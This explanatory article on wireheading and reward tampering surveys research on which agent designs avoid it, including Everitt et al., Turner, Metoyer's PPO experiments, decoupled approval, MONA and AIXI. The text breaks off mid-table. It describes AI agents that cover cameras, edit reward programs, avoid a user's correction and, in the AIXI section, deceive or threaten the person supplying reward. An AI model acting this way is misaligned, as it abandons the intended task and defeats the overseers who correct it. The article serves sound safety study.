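# Model-based reinforcement learning agents and wireheading: which designs avoid reward tampering, and on what assumptions

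## What wireheading is and what is claimed about model-based agents

In reinforcement learning, a program learns how to act by receiving numerical rewards for what it does. Wireheading means getting reward by interfering with the process that produces it, instead of doing the task. Writers on AI safety have argued since at least 2011 about which programs would do this if they could, and about how a designer might remove the motive. Some hold that an agent has no such motive if it plans with a model of the world and judges each plan by what the model predicts will happen.

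Wireheading is named after a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner ran a wire into the reward centre of a rat's brain and gave the rat a bar to push. Each push sent current through the wire (Hibbard, 2013, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*). The rats quickly became addicted to the bar and forgot even to eat and sleep, according to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021), which adds that similar effects have appeared in people with electrodes in the brain as a treatment for mental illness. AISafety.info's *What is wireheading* applies the idea to machines by imagining a counter in the agent's head that determines how satisfied the agent is. If something turns the counter up, the agent becomes very satisfied although it has achieved none of its goals. The worry is that a capable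 artificial agent would find or build its own equivalent of the wire that Olds and Milner installed in the rat.

### The parts of a reinforcement learning agent

A reinforcement learning agent acts in steps. At each step its environment is in some *state*, the agent takes an *action*, the state changes, and the agent receives a *reward*, which is a single number. The *reward function* is the rule that turns information about the state into that number, and in practice it is usually a computer program running on a machine nearby. The agent's own rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. Over an episode of *m* steps, a standard agent looks for the policy that makes the expected total reward as large as possible:

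E[R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ]

Many versions give later rewards somewhat less weight than early ones.

A reward measures how good things are at one step. A *value function* estimates how much reward is still to come from a given state if the agent keeps following a given policy. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists confusing the two first among its practical pitfalls. The difference matters for wireheading because reward reaches the learning algorithm through a chain of physical things, such as a sensor, a program and a wire, and the agent may be able to tamper with any of them. The value function is inside the agent, but the agent usually learns it by starting from a poor guess and correcting it against the rewards it receives, so tampering with the rewards can affect the value function too.

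Some agents also have a *world model*, which predicts the results of actions. A *model-based* agent uses it to evaluate several possible actions, or long sequences of them, before picking one. A *model-free* agent has no world model and learns from experience which actions lead to reward. The essay *My AGI Threat Model* describes a planner that uses the world model to predict what would happen and the value function to judge whether that would be desirable. Such an agent's goals therefore depend on the current state of its value function, which it has learned from reward.

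The agent might score predicted futures with a learned value function, the reward function, or a hand-written utility function (a fixed scoring rule over outcomes). The *evaluator* is whatever part of the agent does the scoring.

### A cleaning robot

An example with invented numbers helps to keep these parts separate. A room holds 10 pieces of trash, and a robot can remove 2 per step. A camera films the room, and at the end of each of five steps a program counts the pieces in the picture and sends the robot minus that count as its reward. If the robot cleans at every step, the counts are 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0, and the rewards add up to −20. If it does nothing, the count is 10 every time and the rewards add up to −50.

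A single step of cleaning shows the difference between reward and value. The robot receives a reward of −8, but the value of its new state, if it keeps cleaning, is −12, the sum of the rewards still to come (−6, −4, −2 and 0).

Suppose the robot instead spends its first step putting a cloth over the camera and then stops work. The program counts no trash in the black picture and sends 0 five times, although 10 pieces lie on the floor at every step. The total of 0 is higher than −20, and no plan can do better while the program stays the same, because a count of trash cannot fall below zero.

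Everitt and colleagues distinguish the *observed reward*, the number that the reward process outputs and the agent receives, from the *intended reward*, the number that would encourage the task the designer had in mind. Cleaning has an observed and an intended reward of −20, while covering the camera has an observed reward of 0 and an intended reward of −50. The Markov decision process, the usual mathematical framework for reinforcement learning, has only one reward because it assumes that the designer can attach rewards to states so that collecting the most reward amounts to completing the task. Everitt and colleagues use two rewards because they question that assumption.

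They also say that an agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event in turn increases its observed reward. Covering the camera with the cloth meets both conditions because the robot can reach the camera and its reward depends on the picture. The robot doesn't have to be built to like covering cameras. The definition concerns means that exist in the environment, so an agent too limited to discover the cloth may have the incentive but never act on it. A design that removes the incentive should keep working as the agent gets more capable, which is why such designs are attractive.

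### Tampering and other ways to get unearned reward

An agent can interfere with the reward process in more than one place. *Reward-function tampering* means changing the program that computes reward, the program's output, or the feedback that trains the program. In the cleaning example, the robot might edit the program to return 0 whatever the picture shows. It could also make the program return a million, a higher reward than the robot could get by using a cloth.

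Everitt and colleagues point to a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets particular sequences of in-game moves execute arbitrary code, so a capable player could in principle set the score directly. They also imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to write its own update, replacing its reward function with one that always returns the maximum. Good reward functions are hard to write from scratch, so developers often train them on human judgements instead. An agent that influences those judgements, or avoids having its reward function corrected, has also changed the function, without touching its source code.

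*Input tampering* changes the program's inputs but not the program itself. The cloth over the camera is one example. Another is the *delusion box*, a device in a 2011 paper by Ring and Orseau that lets an agent raise its observed reward by altering its own observations. Hibbard calls the delusion box a precise analogy to the rat and the bar.

*Reward hacking* is a wider class than either. It covers every way of getting high reward that the designer did not intend, including exploiting a flaw in a reward function that nobody has interfered with. Suppose the robot presses all the trash into one lump during the first step. The camera works, and the program correctly counts one piece at each of the five steps, for a total of −5. The flaw is the designer's decision to count pieces.

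| What the robot does | Observed reward | Intended reward | Type of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans 2 pieces a step | −20 | −20 | The task |
| Covers the camera in the first step | 0 | −50 | Input tampering |
| Edits the program to return 0 | 0 | −50 | Reward-function tampering |
| Presses the trash into one lump in the first step | −5 | −50 | Reward hacking without tampering |

Writers use "wireheading" in different senses. In November 2022 the user leogao posted a short guide, *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place. The guide limits the word to direct interference with the reward signal as it enters the learning algorithm, for instance by setting the memory register that holds it, and treats reward-function tampering and input tampering as separate matters. Everitt and colleagues count interference with the program's output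 as reward-function tampering. Others use "wireheading" for all of these, which makes it a synonym for *reward tampering*. The claim about model-based agents concerns wireheading in this broad sense. Hardly anyone seems to use the word for reward hacking in general, and a commenter under the guide had never heard it used that way.

Leogao's guide distinguishes agents that tamper with their reward, in any of the ways above, from reward hackers that leave the reward process intact. It describes the first as "not caring about the real world" and the second as "caring about the real world in the wrong way". Changing the reward function or the signal requires embeddedness, meaning that the agent is part of the same world as the machinery that computes its reward. A chess program whose score is kept outside the board, for example, has no move that can tamper with it. Input tampering requires that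 the reward function receive incomplete information about the world, so that it can't tell two different states apart. A program that counts visible trash, for instance, can't distinguish a clean room from a covered camera. Leogao thinks that input tampering can happen without embeddedness. One commenter doubted this because an agent that can reach the inputs of its reward function already seems to be embedded.

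None of these boundaries is sharp. The post *Defining AI wireheading* says that no definition will be perfect and aims only for clear cases on each side, with some ambiguous ones in between. The cleaning robot could create an ambiguous case by pushing the trash behind a sofa, out of the camera's view. It would not have touched the camera or the program, but it would have influenced the information the program receives about the room, which is enough to count as input tampering under the definition Everitt and colleagues use.

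### The claim and its narrower form

The claim about model-based agents appears in a comment on leogao's guide. The commenter proposed calling all three types of tampering (with the inputs, the function and the signal) wireheading, because "they are all solved by model-based AI". The claim did not cover reward hacking in leogao's sense, so the lump of trash is not a counterexample.

Another comment asked how, and the explanation also used a cleaning robot. If the robot receives negative reward whenever a camera detects trash, it expects more reward from destroying the camera, so it does. If it can change the reward function, or the feed from the reward function to the learning algorithm, it expects more reward from that and makes the change. According to the explanation, all three happen because the AI is optimising for a higher future reward signal and counts interventions in the chain that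 defines the reward as if they were real improvements.

The proposed solution is to make the AI model-based and have it judge its plans with its *current* value model, the one it has at the moment of planning. The commenter claims that such an agent would "reject all the cases of wireheading". In the example above, the world model predicts that cleaning leaves 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0 pieces of trash on the floor and that covering the camera leaves 10 at every step. The evaluator, which gives higher scores for less trash, rates the plans −20 and −50, so the robot cleans. A plan to edit the reward program also gets −50. The edited program would give a dirty room a high score, but the robot chooses before the edit takes place, using its current evaluator.

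One commenter in the thread objected that this is nothing special. The commenter said that both model-free and model-based learners already choose actions using their current value function, and could not recall an algorithm that predicts how an action would change its own code and then evaluates the action using the changed code. Someone suggested AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised and uncomputable reinforcement learner, as a possible exception. The objector also argued that whether an agent rejects wireheading depends on what its value function contains.

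The answer was "Yes, with caveats". A model-free agent's learned value function is technically a very crude model. The agent also keeps updating this function to fit the rewards it receives after the camera is broken, so an agent that initially assigned a low value to the broken camera may not continue to do so.

The discussion then refined the claim to say that an advanced AI robustly avoids wireheading only if it is model-based *and* its reward or value is a function of the latent variables in its model. The comment contrasts this with a traditional reinforcement learner, whose value function approximates the sum of future rewards. Latent variables represent things the agent does not observe directly. For example, the robot's model might use camera pixels and past experience to estimate how many pieces of trash are in the room, and that estimate is a latent variable. If the model accounts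 for the cloth blocking the camera, the estimate stays at 10 when the picture goes black. Hibbard had proposed a similar approach in 2012, called model-based utility functions.

The narrower wording changes the claim and exposes an assumption in the first version, that the evaluator scores trash. The original explanation gives the same reason for each verdict, that the interference "would lead to less trash getting cleaned up". That reason applies only if the evaluator scores trash. If the current value model scored predicted camera pictures instead, it would give a higher score to covering the camera with the cloth, even though the model itself had not changed. Using the current value model therefore does not by itself prevent the agent from covering the camera.

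*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a post by the same researchers as the reward-tampering paper, also uses the term "current-RF optimiser" for an agent that judges predicted futures by its present reward function (RF). The post suggests that most model-based algorithms could become current-RF optimisers with fairly little work, while model-free algorithms may be harder to convert. An algorithm that needs converting does not have the property yet. On this view, a world model makes the safer design easier to build but does not by itself make the agent safe.

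Two robots with the same accurate world model could therefore do opposite things. Both predict that if they take the cloth, the picture will be black, the reward will be 0 and there will be ten pieces of trash on the floor. A robot takes the cloth if its evaluator scores the reward, but cleans if its evaluator scores the trash. An evaluator that scores the trash looks easy to build with a correct model and a hand-written rule, but most agents have to learn their model, their evaluator or both, often from the signal that the designer wants to protect. For these agents, it is much less obvious whether the claimed protection comes from having a model or from what the evaluator scores.

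## How model-free learners come to tamper with reward

An agent without a world model cannot work out in advance that covering the camera with a cloth would raise its reward. But it may cover the camera once by accident, learn from the reward that follows, and end up doing so in every episode. How easily this happens depends on the learning rule and how the agent explores. Whether the resulting agent *wants* reward is a separate and disputed question.

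### Two learning rules

*Q-learning* is a standard model-free method. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and acts well afterwards. After each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here *r* is the reward the agent has just received, and *s′* is the state it has reached. The maximum is over the actions *a′* it could take next. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves, and γ gives later rewards less weight. Everything inside the square brackets is either a reward already received or an estimate built from earlier rewards, so the rule includes no prediction of what a cloth would do to a picture.

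Suppose the cleaning robot makes one choice per episode, either to clean throughout or to cover the camera and stop, and receives the total reward for all five steps at the end. With no next state, the update rule becomes Q(a) ← Q(a) + α [R − Q(a)], where *R* is that total. The robot starts with estimates of −20 for cleaning, which is correct, and −30 for covering, which is far too low. If it always takes the action with the higher estimate, it will clean in every episode. Each cleaning returns −20 and leaves the estimates unchanged, so the robot never corrects its estimate for covering.

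Learning algorithms usually include some exploration to find mistakes of this kind. If the robot picks an action at random in one episode out of ten, it covers the camera in one episode out of twenty on average, and the chance that it gets through 100 episodes without doing so is about 0.6 percent. The first covering returns 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, the new estimate is

−30 + 0.5 × (0 − (−30)) = −15

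which is higher than −20. From the next episode on, the robot prefers covering, and each repetition raises the estimate further, to −7.5 and then −3.75. A lower learning rate only delays the switch. At 0.2 the first accident moves the estimate to −24 and the second to −19.2, so the robot needs two accidents instead of one.

*Policy-gradient* methods skip the table and adjust the probabilities of actions directly. In the simplest version,

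θ ← θ + α (R − b) ∇ log π(a)

where θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy, π(a) is the probability the policy gives to the action it took, and *b* is a baseline, often the average return so far. The gradient ∇ log π(a) is the direction in which that action becomes more likely. Suppose a single number θ, the log-odds of covering, controls the robot, which now covers 5 percent of the time, and the baseline is −20. Cleaning returns exactly the baseline and changes nothing. One covering returns 20 more than the baseline, and with a step size of 0.1 the probability of covering jumps from 5 to about 26 percent.

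Averaged over many episodes, the update pushes θ towards covering in proportion to p(1 − p) × 20, where *p* is the current probability of covering. The push vanishes as *p* approaches zero, however much more reward covering would bring. It grows as covering becomes more common, up to p = ½, so the habit tends to start slowly and then speed up. A comment under *Physics of RL*, a forum post of March 2026, describes the same pattern, in which a policy wireheads a little at random and the reward makes it wirehead more, until it reliably sets its reward very high and stops anyone from changing it. Learning to stop people doesn't require foresight either. If people sometimes take the cloth away, episodes in which the robot happens to block their path have higher returns, and the update makes blocking more likely.

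In both methods, then, the agent must tamper before learning can strengthen tampering. Neural networks weaken this requirement slightly, because they can generalize from one action to a similar one. A robot that received good rewards whenever a shadow fell across the lens might rate the cloth highly before touching it. But the robot still needs some rewarded experience first, whereas a planner with a good world model can predict the reward from tampering it has never tried.

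### Turner's argument

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reward will probably not be the main thing a trained agent pursues. A note added in September 2023 limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. On this view, a robot that covers the camera in every episode may look as if it wants reward without being a reward optimizer.

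Turner argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" and doesn't give it a goal. Suppose a person presses a button whenever an agent puts trash in a can, and each press strengthens the computations that led to it. Those computations were about trash, since the agent was looking at trash and moving it around. If the agent later learns that the button causes this strengthening, Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because training never strengthened any thoughts about getting button presses.

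Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that pursue reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always comes with reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for the spread of genes but did not produce animals whose main aim is to spread their genes.

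There are also mathematical proofs that some reinforcement learning algorithms eventually learn the policy that collects the most reward, but Turner thinks they have little bearing on real agents. The usual proof for tabular Q-learning requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state. If such a guarantee applied to a real agent, the agent would cross the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug, but a real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself. Turner also suggests that a reflective agent would deliberately avoid tampering. An agent that cares about putting trash away can foresee that pressing the button would make it care about the button instead, and that less trash would then get put away, so it doesn't press the button.

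### What happens when exploration reaches the button

The one-shot robot is a difficult case for this argument. Turner raises the problem in the essay, noting that an AI might hit the reward button while exploring early in training and become more likely to hit it again. Turner's answer is to keep the button away from the AI until it can model the effects of pressing it. That is sensible advice, but the protection comes from restricting access, not from the learning rule. The robot's Q-table holds only two numbers and will never contain a model of how the cloth affects its later behaviour. The robot's long history of cleaning doesn't help either, because a single covering is enough to reverse its preference.

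The deliberate refusal has a related problem, because it requires an agent that can predict how future rewards will change it. A critic in the essay's comments pointed out that such an agent is already doing a kind of model-based prediction, and that if it can foresee the update, it should also be able to foresee the reward. Whether it would then pursue the reward depends on how it evaluates its plans, which the learning rules above don't specify.

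Other critics argued that no rare accident was needed. Human raters, for instance, may give slightly higher marks to whatever pleases them, so reward differs a little from the task in most ordinary situations. A policy that works out what will earn reward then does slightly better almost everywhere, and gradient descent, which adjusts a network step by step towards higher scores, should favour it. Defenders replied that an agent learns only from its own experiences, which its behaviour helps to determine. This reply works for a drug that an agent can avoid, but much less well for small errors in the reward that turn up all the time.

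*Physics of RL* turns this disagreement into a toy model. It separates attempts in which the agent reasons about how to get reward from attempts in which it does the task directly. Each kind has its own success rate, which improves with practice. In a single environment, reasoning about reward wins if it starts with a higher success rate and the direct approach doesn't catch up quickly, or if it improves much faster. Training on more varied environments favours it further, provided that what the agent learns about seeking reward carries over between them at least as well as skill at the individual tasks. Even unlimited training doesn't guarantee this outcome, because an agent could in principle memorise a good action for every situation. The model offers hypotheses more than evidence. For example, it assumes that getting better at the task directly doesn't improve the success rate of reasoning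 about reward, which its author considers unrealistic, and nobody has yet checked its predictions against real training runs.

Turner's argument establishes a distinction between a habit of tampering and a goal of tampering. The robot that learned to cover the camera learned only that. In a room with no cloth, where the way to tamper is to edit a file, its estimates don't cover the file, while an agent that wanted reward would look for it. A tampering habit is therefore likely to spread less than a tampering goal, but in the first room the trash stays on the floor either way.

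The argument is also weaker for language models, because their pretraining text includes discussion of reward. Reinforcement learning may therefore strengthen thoughts about reward that are already present when it begins. Turner noted in the essay that pretraining changes the starting point in a way he had not tried to analyse.

### When abandoning the task does not pay

In the robot example, covering the camera maximises the robot's observed reward. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested a case in which an agent that tampers and gives up on the task gets *less* reward than one that carries on. The learner was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method that keeps each update small. It has a value estimate but no world model.

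The agents played two small grid games. In DoorKey they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps, and in KeyCorridor they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. They received a reward of up to 1 for solving a game, with less for slower solutions. They also received a satiation reward, loosely modelled on hunger. Each agent had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5, grew at every step and fell when an event helped satisfy it. The agent's total drive *D* was the sum of the squared needs, so it started at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The satiation reward for a step was the fall in *D* during that step.

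Under this reward, an agent can collect at most 0.75 per episode, because the falls in drive add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, and drive cannot be negative. Metoyer then gave some of the agents a way to tamper by making one of the games' seven actions, which normally does nothing, reset all three needs to zero. This is input tampering, because the reward function takes the needs as its input.

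Each setting had 20 training runs from different random starting points. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded at least 90 percent of the time near the end of training. "Normalised" in the table means a common adjustment that rescales the learning signal within each small batch of experience.

| Setting | Solved with reset action | Solved without it | Solved with task reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
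| DoorKey, slow needs, normalised | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey, slow needs, not normalised | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey, fast needs, normalised | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey, fast needs, not normalised | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor, slow needs, normalised | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Across the four DoorKey settings, agents with the reset action solved the game in 2 of 80 runs, while agents without it solved the game in 71 of 80. All nine failures without the reset action came from one setting, where the agents kept dropping the key and picking it up again, which is reward hacking but not reward tampering.

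The last column shows how agents did without the satiation reward. Both speeds share the same control runs, because the control agents have no needs that grow. With normalisation, the slow satiation reward helped in DoorKey when agents could not reset it, but when they could, it was worse than no satiation reward. Without normalisation, the controls never learned DoorKey, so those rows cannot show whether a resettable reward is worse than none. KeyCorridor gives a cleaner comparison, because the agents learned it every time unless they had the reset action.

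The agents got less reward this way than they could have. An agent that fails the game gets at most 0.75. Metoyer computed solutions for 200 sampled layouts of each game. In DoorKey, at the two speeds used for tampering, these solutions showed that an agent could get at least 1.46 on every layout by resetting its needs once or twice and then solving the game. The trained agents got about 0.7. A perfect optimiser would have both tampered and done the task, so an analysis of incentives alone would not have predicted that the agents would fail the game.

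The agents' choices stayed close to random in most respects, and they did not press the reset button compulsively. An agent choosing at random among the seven actions would press reset on 14 percent of steps. These agents pressed it on 6 to 10 percent of steps at the slow speed and 19 to 27 percent at the fast speed. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six. Metoyer therefore prefers to say that PPO failed to learn the task, rather than that it learned to tamper.

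His explanation, which he did not test, is that an almost random agent already presses the button often enough to keep its needs low and collect nearly all the satiation reward, and that these frequent small rewards drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. Exploration did find the goal. Half of the DoorKey runs with the reset action had reached it within about 27,000 of their 2 million steps, but very few went on to learn how to reach it again. An easy tampering action can therefore ruin training even if the agent never comes to prefer it, whereas the robot's estimate for covering rose until covering became its first choice.

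A large enough penalty for pressing the button got agents to complete the task again. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, 3 of 20 DoorKey runs succeeded, and with 0.1 all 20 did, though they learned more slowly than agents without the button. Metoyer had predicted that the agents would keep tampering at 0.1, and this was one of 9 hypotheses, out of 23, that failed. The evidence comes from two small games and essentially one configuration of one algorithm. He did not vary the setting that encourages PPO to keep its choices random, which may matter a good deal because the agents failed by continuing to act randomly. A penalty also requires the designer to know which action is tampering.

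### Decoupled approval

Designers can protect a model-free learner without identifying the tampering action in advance. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar, Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind, 2020) proposes *decoupled approval*, which replaces reward for what happened with a supervisor's approval of an action. The supervisor judges a different action from the one the agent carries out.

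In each state the agent draws two actions from its policy independently. It carries out the first, *a*, and asks the supervisor to rate the second, *ã*. The update then changes the probability of *ã* only. Suppose that carrying out *a* corrupts the feedback channel and adds an amount C(a) to whatever rating comes through. The agent receives A(ã) + C(a), where A(ã) is the honest rating, and the average contribution of the corruption to a policy-gradient update is

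E[C(a)] × E[∇ log π(ã)] = 0

The expectation splits into two factors because the two actions, *a* and *ã*, are independent. The second factor is always zero because the probabilities of all actions must add up to one. In ordinary training *a* and *ã* are the same action, so the expectation doesn't split, and actions that inflate the feedback become more likely.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the supervisor rates cleaning at +1 and covering the camera at −1, and that a covered camera adds 5 to any rating. In ordinary training, covering receives −1 + 5 = 4, while cleaning receives 1. With decoupled approval, the robot can ask about one action while carrying out another. If it covers the camera, it receives 6 when it asks about cleaning and 4 when it asks about covering. If it cleans, it receives 1 and −1 respectively. Cleaning is rated 2 points higher in both cases, so accidentally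 covering the camera no longer teaches the robot to cover it.

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato, Ngo and colleagues, also 2020) describes a test environment built by the same group. Most simulators deliver reward through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can affect. In REALab, the feedback passes through blocks in a simulated 3D world, and the agent can change the feedback it learns from by pushing them. Standard reinforcement learning agents learned to tamper with the blocks, while agents with decoupled approval learned the intended task. These were early tests in a simple simulated world, but they show that decoupled approval can prevent tampering in neural networks that learn from images, as well as in the mathematical analysis.

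The protection depends on the form of the corruption. Adding 5 to every rating does no harm, but if tampering made the supervisor approve of covering the camera in particular, A(ã) for that action would rise and the robot would learn to cover it. The method is also more demanding for the supervisor, who has to judge actions the agent has not carried out. The ratings have to take account of long-term consequences, because the learner cannot add up later feedback itself without crediting covering the camera with all the inflated ratings that follow.

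### Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma, Lindner and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", addresses tampering that takes several steps to set up. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early action credit for rewards that come much later, which is how it discovers long plans, including plans to tamper. MONA trains each action only on the feedback for that step. To make up for the lost foresight, an overseer adds approval for actions that look useful for the future.

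A change to the robot example illustrates both halves of the method. Suppose the robot spends the whole first step fetching the cloth, for a reward of −10, and covers the camera in the second step, after which every reward is 0. The total is −10, compared with −20 for cleaning, so ordinary training favours fetching the cloth. Under myopic training, the robot compares −10 for fetching with −8 for cleaning, so it cleans.

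A myopic robot would also turn down useful preparation. A wide broom that takes one step to fetch and then removes 5 pieces a step would bring rewards of −10, −5, 0, 0 and 0, a total of −15. The robot never fetches it, because −10 is worse than −8. If the overseer sees what the broom is for and adds 5 points of approval, fetching scores −5 and the robot learns to do it. The cloth gets no such bonus as long as the overseer sees no use for it, even if the overseer doesn't realise that it is part of a plan to tamper.

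Farquhar and colleagues tried MONA in three settings. The one closest to the robot is a grid in which the agent should push a single box into a hole while a camera watches. It resembles a toy problem that Stuart Armstrong described in 2015. The agent can collect more reward by first blocking the camera's view with a box and then pushing more boxes into the hole. It learned this plan under ordinary reinforcement learning but not under MONA. The other two settings used language models on two-step tasks. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and ordinary training led it to write tests that were easy to pass. MONA prevented the multi-step hack in both of these settings, using the same information as ordinary training.

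Under this method, the agent can plan for the long term only about as well as the overseer can. If the overseer cannot see the value of a clever strategy, it looks no different to them from the cloth, and the agent will not learn it. The approval must also come from the overseer's own judgement of the action. If the overseer waited to see how the episode turned out before rating the first step, that rating would reflect the later reward, and the plan to tamper would be rewarded again.

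MONA's myopia does not prevent tampering that is rewarded within a single step. In the original example, the robot receives 0 in the first step for covering the camera and −8 for cleaning, so a myopic robot also covers the camera unless the overseer's disapproval outweighs the 8-point difference. Pressing the reset button in *Satisfied, Not Solving* is also rewarded immediately. A harmless-looking first step can lead to the same problem. An overseer might well approve of a cleaning robot picking up a cloth, and the robot could then cover the camera in one step.

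## Why a planner that maximises predicted reward tampers

A model-free robot learns to cover the camera by doing it accidentally and getting more reward. A planner with a good world model doesn't need that accident. If it scores plans by predicted reward, it can work out how much reward covering the camera would bring before it touches the cloth, and a better model makes this estimate more accurate.

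### The standard planner

Everitt and colleagues write this agent down as a short procedure. At time *t* the agent has the current state and a predictive model, which gives the probability of any sequence of future rewards if the agent follows a policy π until the last step *m*. For every possible policy it computes

V(π) = E[Rₜ₊₁ + … + Rₘ | sₜ, π]

and it then acts on the policy with the highest value. Trash does not appear in the formula. To predict rewards well, the model probably has to represent the room, the camera and the counting program, since the reward depends on all of them. But the planner adds up only the rewards, so what the model predicts about the floor matters only through its effect on that number.

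The cleaning robot needs three ordinary facts to work out that it can gain by covering its camera with a cloth: cloth blocks light, a black picture shows no trash, and the program sends minus the trash count as reward. It could have learned the first from seeing a cloth over a lamp. From these facts it predicts a total reward of −20 for cleaning and 0 for covering the camera, so it covers the camera in the first step, without ever having tried it before. The Q-learner in the earlier example could go on cleaning because its estimate for covering the camera was wrong, but a planner with an accurate model doesn't make that error.

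The robot may try the cloth even if it expects the cloth to fail. Suppose its model gives the cloth a probability *p* of working. The robot can plan to try the cloth and go back to cleaning if the first reward is −10. If the cloth fails, the remaining rewards are −8, −6, −4 and −2, for a total of −30. The expected total from trying the cloth is therefore −30(1 − *p*), which is more than the −20 from cleaning from the start whenever *p* is above one third.

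### Finding tampering incentives in a diagram

Going through the plans one by one works for a robot with a handful of options. For larger problems, Everitt and colleagues use *causal influence diagrams*, which show the parts of a decision problem that can affect one another. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing can influence another. A dotted arrow into a square marks information that the agent has when it decides. For the robot, two chains matter:

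- action → trash on the floor → picture → reward
- action → cloth → picture → reward

An agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if that thing lies on a directed path from one of the agent's decisions to a reward. The trash and the cloth both lie on such paths. The designer wanted the robot to get reward through the trash, but reward from either path counts equally towards the sum. If the camera were out of the robot's reach, there would be no arrow from action to cloth, and this test would rule out an instrumental goal to cover the camera.

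A further rule covers information. If every path from a thing to the reward runs through the agent's own later decisions, the agent can have only one reason to influence that thing, which is to learn more from it. Suppose a scale under the bin determined the reward and the robot used the camera only to find trash. The picture would then affect the reward only through what the robot did next. The robot might have reason to wipe the lens but none to fake the picture. (The scale, of course, would lie on a path of its own.)

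A diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but can't establish one, because an arrow means only that one thing *can* depend on another. If the program sent 0 for every picture, a designer who knew only how the parts were connected would draw the same arrows, but the robot would gain nothing by covering the camera. Everitt and colleagues therefore claim only that a standard agent *may* have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function or the function's inputs. They name an exception, an agent whose reward function already gives the maximum in every state. Finding out whether an agent gains from tampering requires numbers, such as the −20 and 0 above.

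Even a finding that the agent has no incentive to tamper depends on the causal diagram being right. Each missing arrow assumes that one variable does not directly affect another, and that assumption may become false if, for example, a robot finds a stepladder and can reach something it couldn't before.

### A gridworld with changeable rewards

Everitt and colleagues also built a small world in which an agent can alter its own reward function. The agent moves around a grid and pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. At each step it receives

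reward = *d* × (diamonds in the goal area) + *r* × (rocks in the goal area)

where *d* and *r* are parameters that belong to two tiles on the grid. Each time the agent stands on one of these tiles, its parameter flips between −1 and +1. A third tile represents the user. When the agent visits it, the user sets both parameters to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The episode begins with the values the wrong way round, so that rocks earn reward and diamonds lose it.

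The designer hopes that the agent will pass the user, receive the correction and gather diamonds. This depends on two conditions: the agent must not walk around the user, and it must not step on the parameter tiles. The grid holds one diamond and two rocks, which gives the following rewards per step once the objects are in place:

| What the agent does | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
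| Visits the user, then delivers the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user and delivers both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Flips the diamond parameter, avoids the user and delivers everything | 3 | −1 |

An optimal standard agent ends up with both parameters at +1 and collects everything. Removing the parameter tiles would not fix the problem, because the agent would still receive a reward of 2 per step by avoiding the user, but only 1 by accepting the correction.

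In the diagram, the tampering path runs from the first action to the reward parameters and from there to the reward. The agent cannot distinguish this path from the others. Everitt and colleagues point out that an ordinary Markov decision process does not specify which tiles make up the reward function, so somebody has to interpret them that way. The planner treats stepping on a parameter tile as a way to make diamonds yield reward, much as it treats pushing a diamond into the goal area as a way to make that diamond yield reward. Agents that score the future differently behave differently on the same grid, and some of them go to the user.

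### AIXI and the delusion box

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, is a useful check on whether a planner this simple tampers only because its designers left out some kind of intelligence, since AIXI has as much of the relevant kind as anyone knows how to define. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a set-up in which the agent sends out an action and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. AIXI considers every computer program that would have produced its whole history so far, and gives a program of *n* bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. It uses this weighted mixture to predict the future, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward up to some horizon. Heinisch's *Universal agents and utility functions* notes that this would take infinite computing power and a device that can tell whether any program will ever stop.

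Heinisch pictures AIXI's reward as bars on a screen, which the agent tries to raise as high as possible by any means it has. If a person rewards it by pushing a button, a clever enough AIXI can deceive or threaten that person, or get someone else to take their place. AIXI has the best possible world model and uses it only to increase its reward.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, the 2011 paper that introduced the delusion box, tests whether a different objective would help. Ring and Orseau split the environment into an inner environment, which produces each observation, and the box, which the observation passes through before it reaches the agent. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, an ordinary act in the inner environment and a program for the box to run on the incoming observation. At first the program leaves observations unchanged. The inner environment has no access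 to the program, so what the agent does with the box doesn't affect it.

Four agents based on AIXI then face the same choice. They use the same methods for prediction and planning but differ in what they score and how they weight the future.

| Agent | What it scores | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward it receives, between 0 and 1 | Sets its reward to 1 for good |
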